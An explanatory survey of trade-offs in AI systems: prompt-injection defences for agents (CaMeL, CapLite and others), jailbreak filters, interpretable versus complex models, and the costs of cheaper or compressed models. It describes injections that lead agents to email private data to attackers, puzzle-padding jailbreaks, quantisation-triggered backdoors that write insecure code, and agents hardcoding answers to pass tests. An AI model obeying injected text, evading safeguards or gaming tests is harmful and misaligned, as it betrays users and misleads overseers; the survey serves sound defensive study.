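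Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, trained agents on explanations of the mistakes they had made under attack. When the agents were not under attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks they completed rose from 27.8% to 37.1% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 60.8% to 51.6% for Qwen3-8B. The training examples also show tools being used successfully, which may have helped the weaker agent more. Against Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks succeeded in 1% of cases, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% on a different benchmark.

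The trained Qwen3-8B wrote about 14% less text per response, so it was slightly cheaper to run. However, a company could not safely make the agent faster by turning off the reasoning it does before acting. When the researchers did this, the success rate of fixed attacks rose from 1% to 14%.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure after a hundred would have been 99%, so some cases were much harder to break than others.

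### Limiting what the agent can do

Designers can also assume that injected text will fool the model, and so restrict what can happen next. A team that included two of AgentDojo's creators presented the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to Julie.

1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, summarise them, send the result to Julie.
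2. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps the notes where the planning model cannot read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where every value came from and whether a written policy allows the call. A policy might, for example, forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

If the notes contain an instruction to email the attacker, the second model may write a bad summary. But the program has no line that sends anything to the attacker, and the second model cannot add one.

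This protection can fail when agents work in teams. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three connected agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained an injection, and the coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent for delivery. The third agent treated the whole message, including the injected part, as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped the attack.

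Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, while the undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that other designs that control an agent's actions used up to three times the computation of an unprotected agent, and that some of these designs refused complex tasks early. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

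### Why later tests of CaMeL found a higher price

Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with its developers' code and policies and found much larger losses. The table shows benign utility without and with CaMeL.

| Model | All 57 tasks | Travel (20 tasks) | Slack (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% → 53% | 70% → 70% | 95% → 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% → 40% | 55% → 55% | 95% → 24% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89% → 39% | 80% → 60% | 95% → 19% |
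| GPT-4o-mini | 67% → 26% | 65% → 10% | 76% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 28% | 60% → 25% | 81% → 24% |

Part of the difference probably comes from the models. The planning model has to write a correct program before seeing any data, which is harder for a small model than for o3. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on their multi-agent version of CaMeL and also found that more capable models tended to lose less utility.

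The loss of utility also depends on the kind of task. With CaMeL, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on travel tasks but more than half their utility on Slack tasks. Most of the travel requests contain all the information the agent needs, while none of the Slack requests do. One Slack request asks the agent to invite Dora and find her email address on her website. Anyone who controls the website could put a different address there, so a strict policy has to block the invitation or ask the user. Some of CaMeL's utility loss therefore comes directly from treating outside data as untrusted, and a better model would not remove it.

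The tests also differ in that Ma and colleagues left out the 40 office tasks, while Narisetty and colleagues list the 77% and 84% as results under attack. Because the model and the tasks changed together, readers cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed.

CaMeL also requires someone to write policies for each application. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation on AgentDyn in which CaMeL had zero utility with every model. But its protection is strong, with adaptive attacks succeeding in at most 1.8% of cases in the tests on AgentDojo.

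Lighter designs can keep more of an agent's usefulness, at least on some tasks. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions that a language model writes for the task. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's benign utility only slightly on AgentDojo, from 66.7% to 63.2%, but cut it from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss of usefulness on the AgentDojo benchmark. Its main agent sends separate workers to read outside material and accepts only short answers in a fixed format. With this defence, the agent completed 64.4% of tasks when not under attack, against 63.5% without it, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases. The gain is smaller than one task in 97, so it shows only that the design did little harm. Isolation may offset some of its own drawbacks, because the main agent has less irrelevant text to read. In the same study, undefended agents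 completed 44% of short tasks and 19% of long ones.

### When small models write their own rules

Many companies run small models on their own machines to save money or protect data. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested four existing designs and a new one on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer, using AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. The last column shows roughly how many tokens each completed task takes, calculated by dividing tokens per attempt by utility under attack.

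| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 | 156,000 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 | 169,000 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 | 81,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 | 344,000 |
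| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 | 59,000 |

At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 10,000 completed tasks would cost about $560 with no defence, $590 with CapLite and $3,440 with CaMeL. CaMeL is expensive here because it often fails and because it prompts the model up to ten times to repair a broken program.

The four older designs all rely on something the agent's own model writes. The model writes a set of permissions in Progent, a plan in IPIGuard and a list of constraints in DRIFT, and a mistake in any of these can let an attack through. In CaMeL, the model writes a program, and a mistake usually makes the task fail. With one model, 68% of attempts never produced a program that ran.

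CapLite uses fixed code, not the model, to apply its security rules. The code sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something. The model must list every change it plans to make before it reads any outside data. The code then allows a change only if the recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request. An injection can still affect the wording of a message or the final answer, but it cannot add a payment or redirect one.

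Under attack, utility is 21 points lower with CapLite than with no defence. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the plan had left out a necessary change. Another 8% to 12% occurred because CapLite asked the user to confirm a value and the test provided no reply. A real user could answer, so CapLite would complete more tasks in practice, but answering would take some of the user's time.

Gemma-4-12B, which reliably writes working programs, completed 13.5 percentage points more of the attacked tasks with CaMeL than with CapLite. This is partly because the programs used in CaMeL can repeat steps and choose later ones based on earlier results.

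### Screening a chatbot for misuse

The defences above protect an honest user from a third party. Chatbot companies also have to stop users from getting help with, for example, making a chemical weapon, and the filters they use can turn away honest people. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Researchers wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

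In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic tested a revised version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the attempts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a later public contest, a participant found a universal jailbreak.

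A successor reduced both refusals and extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. A small check examines every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small check uses 0.5% of the main model's computation, the larger classifier uses 25%, and 2% of conversations reach it, the total is $0.5\% + 0.02 \times 25\% = 1\%$. A false alarm from the small check adds a little computation instead of causing a refusal.

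These losses are much smaller than PIGuard's, partly because the classifiers look for a few dangerous subjects, whereas PIGuard has to detect malicious instructions in documents that often contain harmless ones. The risk of losing information also grows with the number of documents an agent reads. If a filter wrongly deletes something important from 2% of documents, a task that needs 20 documents has a 33% chance of losing something.

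Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million conversations. If ten of those conversations were with people who wanted help with a weapon, at least 490 of the refusals would go to honest people. Chemistry students and biologists would probably receive more than their share, but you can't see this in an average over all traffic.

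## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

A model is interpretable if people can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. On data in tables, such as hospital records, using an interpretable model often reduces accuracy only slightly, and sometimes not at all. For language, nobody has built an interpretable model that comes close to the leading ones. Many engineers assume that interpretability reduces accuracy, because the most accurate models are often the most complicated.

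### Readable models and later explanations

Some models are short enough to read in full. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
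3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases, the model predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS learned these rules from data in Florida. It searches for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point.

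Nobody can read a large neural network or a thousand decision trees in this way, so engineers often apply a second method afterwards to explain what the model did. SHAP, a common one, divides each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. Unlike the three rules, which are themselves the model, such an explanation only approximates it, so it can be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

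### How an additive model scores a patient

Additive models are more flexible than a rule list but still readable. They give each input its own score and add up the scores:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

In logistic regression, every $f_i$ is a straight line. An additive model allows curves, so the risk from age can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Engineers can graph each curve. The optional last sum covers pairs of inputs that matter in combination, and engineers can draw each pair's effect as a heat map.

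In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Suppose a patient is 86 and has a temperature above 41.5°C, and all the other scores are zero.

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.85 |

The predicted risk of death is $1/(1+e^{0.85}) \approx 30\%$. For a 45-year-old with the same fever, the age score would be −0.27 and the risk 19%. A doctor who thinks the model gives too much weight to fever can see which number to question.

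### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data, that is, tables with meaningful columns such as age or the number of earlier arrests. Complex models are especially good at finding useful patterns in raw data such as pixels, but in a well-prepared table, people have already done much of that work.

Interpretability can even raise a model's accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

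Rudin's best-known comparison is with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but the three-rule list had similar error rates on the Florida data. Typing errors are also more likely in a long questionnaire. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$ for 130 answers and only 3% for the rule list's three inputs. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge could see that omission at once if the model were public.

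Matching the accuracy of COMPAS doesn't show that a readable model can match the best complex one. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites more relevant research, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones.

Rudin also argues that explanations made after a model is built can mislead. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in these data, so the approximation could have worked even if COMPAS used only age and criminal record. In another example, a heat map shows which parts of a photograph an image classifier relied on. The map looks almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so it cannot explain why the classifier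 chose one over the other.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, shows a similar problem with SHAP on Titanic passenger records. SHAP assigned the same input value different contributions for different passengers, but its plots did not show which other inputs caused the difference.

These are good reasons not to justify a prison sentence with an after-the-fact explanation, but weaker reasons not to use such explanations to look for faults. Rudin accepts that even an imperfect explanation would have exposed one case of shortcut learning, in which a network relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images.

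### What the benchmarks show

More recent benchmarks favour complex models, though often by small margins. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and gave each method an Elo rating, as in chess. If two methods have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that the first does better on a dataset is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning. In 2025, boosted trees still performed strongly, and tabular foundation models did best on small datasets. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as examples and predicts the remaining rows without further training.

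These models have since improved a lot. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the autumn 2026 ratings of 99 methods. The table compares some of them with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model that includes terms for pairs of inputs.

| Method | Rating | Expected wins against EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 65% |
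| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | n/a |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% |

The last three ratings are for combinations of several tuned versions. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, has a rating of 1,220.

A rating reflects how often a method wins, but not by how much. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 17.8% below XGBoost's, 20.6% below EBM's and 33.8% below the linear model's. This suggests that on a typical dataset, EBM's error is only about 3% or 4% higher than XGBoost's. Foundation models also seem to have a modest lead in plain accuracy. *TabTune* (2025) reports average accuracies of 85% to 88% for foundation models and 83% to 86% for boosted trees, a difference of roughly 20 correct answers per 1,000. The best foundation models of 2026 may have widened this gap.

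The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies widely between datasets. Koike compared several methods, mostly at their default settings, on two well-known datasets, one on income and one on bicycle rentals. The income results are given as AUC, where higher is better, and the bicycle rental results as error, where lower is better.

| Model | Income (AUC) | Bicycle rentals (error) | Graphs to read for rentals |
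|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.907 | 141.9 | None needed |
| EBM, single inputs only | 0.928 | 99.8 | 13 |
| BAM, 15 simple pairs | 0.912 | 66.0 | 15 |
| EBM, with pairs | 0.929 | 49.4 | 78 |
| XGBoost | 0.928 | 40.6 | Not readable |

An additive model loses no accuracy when predicting income. Bicycle rentals depend more on combinations of inputs, probably because commuters create a morning rush on working days but not at weekends. Adding terms for pairs of inputs halves EBM's error on rentals, but that error is still 22% higher than XGBoost's.

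The table also shows that interpretability is a matter of degree. A person can look at 78 graphs, but many of EBM's curves are jagged and hard to check against common sense. Koike's model, BAM, limits each pair to a single smooth hill or valley, which is easier to check but less accurate. A hospital readmission model from Caruana and colleagues is a more extreme case, with 4,456 terms. It matched boosted trees (both had an AUC of 0.78), but nobody would study every term. The researchers say a doctor can still examine one patient's prediction, because fewer than 100 terms usually matter.

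Some researchers want to combine the accuracy of foundation models with readability. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses a foundation model to produce the curves of an additive model in one step. A doctor could then read the curves without understanding the network that produced them.

### The asthma rule

Benchmarks measure accuracy on held-out cases, so they can miss the main benefit of a readable model. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. Their neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

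The warning came from another program, which learned readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Using this rule to keep patients with asthma out of hospital would take away the care that had lowered their risk.

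The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. Engineers knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care that made their risk look lower than it was.

As with the ink marks in the skin-cancer photographs, an ordinary test cannot reveal the asthma rule, and removing the rule would probably lower the test score slightly. TabArena would also miss such rules, because it includes only datasets that are appropriate to split at random into training and test cases.

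When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 1990s records, it learned the asthma pattern too, but this time it appeared on a graph. An engineer can set that score to zero and leave the rest of the model alone. The graphs also revealed two problems that the original researchers had not recognised:

- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps also because these patients received earlier or more intensive care.
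- The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated these as normal and recorded them as 0, as they had for 91% of patients. If a hospital gave the model a real heart rate of 80, the model would have no training cases to rely on.

The additive model was also at least as accurate as the alternatives in the 2015 test, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. With 4,352 test patients, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the ranking is uncertain, but the results show no sign that readability reduced accuracy.

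Judging a readable model still takes knowledge of the subject. The graph for chest pain shows what the model learned, but only further investigation can establish whether the pattern is safe to use. Deleting the asthma score may leave part of the false pattern in related scores, such as the one for lung disease. Doctors sent so few patients with asthma home that their true risk there cannot be estimated from the records.

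### Language models

Each weight in a language model can contribute to many unrelated tasks, which makes the model very hard to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build more interpretable models. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

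The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, and called that part a circuit. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit, and capability by how well the whole model predicted text.

The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One part detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a third copies this information to the end of the text.

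For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models could have both simpler circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

Reading a circuit can expose a weakness, just as reading the pneumonia model did. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

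It is unclear how well this method would work on larger models or more complex circuits. The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

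Leading language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this text is becoming a less complete record of how the models reach their answers. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI says it expects the trend to continue.

### Choosing by data and task

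When the data is a table with meaningful columns, a team can train both a readable model and a complex one and compare their accuracy. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing unreadable models for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. If a hospital finds an accuracy gap as small as the one for income, it has little reason to accept a model its doctors can't check.

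A large gap in accuracy can mean that the readable model is missing a useful combination of inputs, or that the complex model has learned another misleading pattern like the asthma rule. Engineers can investigate by adding likely pairs of inputs to the additive model. If the gap remains, the choice depends on how much harm a hidden error could do. A bicycle company can reasonably choose XGBoost because it can correct a bad forecast the next day, but a hospital that sends the wrong patient home may be unable to correct its mistake.

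There are fewer interpretable models for images, because a single pixel means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate on images, but argues that designers can make parts of them interpretable without losing accuracy. Adversarial training may also make networks easier to interpret, since robust networks tend to rely on features that people recognise.

When the input is text, a designer can sometimes keep the prediction interpretable by using a language model for only part of the task. For example, a language model could extract a patient's symptoms from a doctor's notes, and an additive model could calculate the risk from those symptoms. Staff could then check the symptoms against the notes and see how much each one affected the score, even though they could not follow how the language model had found them.

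## What does a cheaper or faster AI system give up?

A cheap system often scores nearly as well on average as an expensive one, but the average can hide worse performance on long, hard or unusual cases, where a cheap system tends to lose the most.

To compare two systems, a team has to count several costs. It pays for training and tuning once, but pays for computation on every answer and wages for every answer that a person checks. If the team spends $F$ once and then runs $N$ tasks,

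$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{F}{N} + c_{\text{answer}} + c_{\text{check}}$$

Spending more up front can lower later costs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, used a one-time search to find shorter prompts for a question-answering system. This cut the cost of each run with GPT-3.5 by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

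Delay is a separate concern, and its importance depends on the job. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had work that could wait, sometimes overnight. Voice agents had to respond fast enough to keep up with a conversation. Teams often chose the strongest model available because its cost was negligible next to the wages of doctors or senior engineers.

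### Accuracy against cost

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy rewards developers for spending more. For example, they can run a model many times and keep an answer that passes a test. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, solved almost no problems with one try per problem, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues retested three published programming agents on 164 short problems and compared them with simple methods, such as running one model up to five times with slightly more randomness each time. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than rerunning the model this way, and one of the agents cost over 50 times as much.

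A better comparison plots each system's accuracy against its cost. The Pareto front is the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The score is Artificial Analysis' index of general ability.

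| Model | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 | 36 |

Carbon is off the front because Neon is better in all three columns. Choosing between Neon and Fable is harder, since Fable scores four points higher but costs four times as much and takes twice as long. A team could also send a random half of its tasks to each model, for an average score of 63 at $16.49. A third model that scores 63 is therefore worth considering only if it costs less than that.

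The trade-off between cost and performance can shift when prices change, even if the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score at 60% of its cost during a launch discount. At the standard price, it would cost about 1.2 times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

A high price does not guarantee a place on the Pareto front of cost and accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, and the most expensive run was on the front for only one benchmark. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Paying for more reasoning did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models date from 2025, so the exact counts are out of date.

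A single score can also hide a loss that matters to a particular user. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than its predecessor. On one coding test it scored 14 points lower, because it more often left out key facts.

### What compression loses

Compression makes a model smaller, so that it needs less memory and usually answers faster. Engineers have three main methods:

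- *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits.
- *Pruning* sets the least useful weights to zero.
- *Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

In simple quantisation, software divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. With $b$ bits, the size of a step is

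$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

If a model's weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, storing them in 4 bits gives steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. With 8 bits, the steps are about 0.006. A single unusual weight of 7.0 would stretch the 4-bit steps to 0.52, leaving only four values for all the other weights.

Average accuracy can understate the damage from compression because newly wrong answers are partly offset by newly correct ones. If compression turns 300 of 10,000 answers from right to wrong and corrects 250 others, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, even though 550 answers have changed. In 2024, Abhinav Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft found many such "flips" in compressed language models.

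The damage can also be concentrated in a small group. If accuracy on a rare illness that makes up 2% of cases falls from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy drops by just 0.4 points. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google found that pruning image classifiers mostly harmed their performance on unusual images and made them more sensitive to noise and blur.

Language models show similar losses on long texts. In 2025, Anmol Mekala and colleagues tested five models on tasks with long inputs or long answers. Quantisation to 8 bits lowered accuracy by about 0.8% on average, while 4-bit methods lowered it by up to 59% on long inputs. The losses tended to be worse in languages other than English. One 4-bit method hardly affected Qwen-2.5 72B but lowered Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 32% on the same task, so a team has to test the exact version it plans to use.

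Making a model cheaper or faster can also weaken its safety training. Kejia Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that common quantisation methods made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, though a small repair to the weights could largely restore the refusals. Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that models became less safe after being distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The distillation examples taught reasoning and may have weakened the models' earlier safety training.

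Quantisation can activate an attack hidden in a model. Researchers at ETH Zurich have built models that behave normally at full precision but write insecure code once a user quantises them. A safety test on the original model would not detect the attack.

Customers do not always know which version of a model they are using. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted services with copies of the same open-weight models that the company ran itself. Twenty-four of the services scored significantly lower, compared with about three expected by chance. Providers save money by quantising weights and limiting the length of answers, and some also have bugs. The average margin of error was about 4 points, so the comparison would miss smaller losses.

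### Paying for robustness

With adversarial training, most of the extra computation needed for robustness happens during training. With the usual ten attack steps, each weight update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. The finished model needs no more computation per answer than an ordinary model of the same size. In 2020, Eric Wong and colleagues showed that a single attack step could work nearly as well. But single-step training sometimes fails suddenly, leaving a model that resists the weak attack used in training but almost no stronger attacks.

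Developers of reasoning models can instead use more computation when the model answers to make it more robust. In January 2025, OpenAI attacked its o1-preview and o1-mini models while varying how long they reasoned. For many attacks, including instructions hidden in web pages, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had not been trained on those attacks. Longer reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. Some attacks worked by getting the model to reason less or to reason unproductively.

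In 2025, Tong Wu and colleagues confirmed the benefit for smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning made models less robust if attackers could read it. Longer reasoning is more likely to reveal a secret.

Jianli Zhao and colleagues attacked four reasoning models from 2025 by putting long, harmless puzzles before forbidden requests. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The models used their extra computation on the puzzle, which seems to have weakened their attention to the harmful request.

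### Asking several times

A team can also run a task three times and take the majority answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

This triples the computing cost, but it need not add much delay if the three runs happen at once.

Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions showed that repeated runs of one model share many errors. If half of a 10% error rate comes from questions that the model always gets wrong, voting across runs cannot remove those five percentage points, and the error rate falls only to about 5.8%.

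Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, give a simple formula for shared errors:

$$P_{\text{vote}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho\,p$$

Here $p$ is the error rate of one answer and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the answers fail together. The table applies their estimates of $\rho$ to three answers, each with a 10% error rate.

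| Source of the three answers | $\rho$ | Error after voting |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 2.8% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 3.4% |
| One model, with varied randomness | 0.18 | 4.1% |
| One model | 0.42 | 5.8% |

Adding votes cannot reduce the error rate below $\rho p$. Patel and colleagues, whose company sells agent software, report 3.4 errors per million from up to 13 votes by models that are wrong $p = 5\%$ of the time. With an error correlation of $\rho = 0.08$, their formula gives at least $0.08 \times 5\% = 0.4\%$, or 4,000 errors per million. The reported figure is believable only if the models' errors were almost independent.

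Evidence suggests that different language models' errors are rarely independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models in 2025. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

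### Trying the cheap model first

A team can start with a cheap model and pay for a stronger one only when the first answer fails a check, instead of paying for three answers every time. Figures from December 2026 show what this could save. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, its new model with downloadable weights, solved 65.4% of the tasks in an internal coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo cost $1.41 per task, a tenth as much as Opus, and was about 3.5 times as fast.

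Suppose Opus can solve every task that Ergo can, and a free check always recognises a wrong answer. Every task goes to Ergo first, and the 35% that fail go on to Opus. If an Opus attempt costs 1, the average cost is

$$0.10 + 0.35 \times 1 = 0.45$$

The team solves 85% of its tasks for 45% of the cost of using Opus alone. The average time per task falls from about 50 minutes to 32, but tasks that need both models take about 64 minutes.

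Real checks make two kinds of mistake. If a check accepts a share $f$ of Ergo's wrong answers and rejects a share $r$ of its right ones, then

$$\text{tasks solved} = 0.85 - 0.20f \qquad \text{cost} = 0.10 + 0.65r + 0.35(1-f)$$

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Tasks solved | Cost against Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 85% | 45% |
| Strict | 5% | 40% | 84% | 69% |
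| Balanced | 20% | 20% | 81% | 51% |
| Lenient | 50% | 10% | 75% | 34% |
| None | 100% | 0% | 65% | 10% |

With the lenient check, 17.5 tasks in 100 end with a wrong answer from Ergo that the check has accepted. Opus would have solved 10 of them. The lenient check is still better than choosing tasks for Opus at random, which would cost 55% as much as Opus alone to reach the same 75% success rate.

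A model can pass the software tests used to check its code without solving the problem. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible answers directly into their programs to get past the tests.

The savings also depend on the tasks. On Amazon's very long coding tasks, Ergo solved 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. If Ergo still cost a tenth as much, trying it first would save only about 10%. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus (74.2% against 71.3%), so it must have solved some tasks that Opus failed. With a perfect check, the two models together would solve more than either alone.

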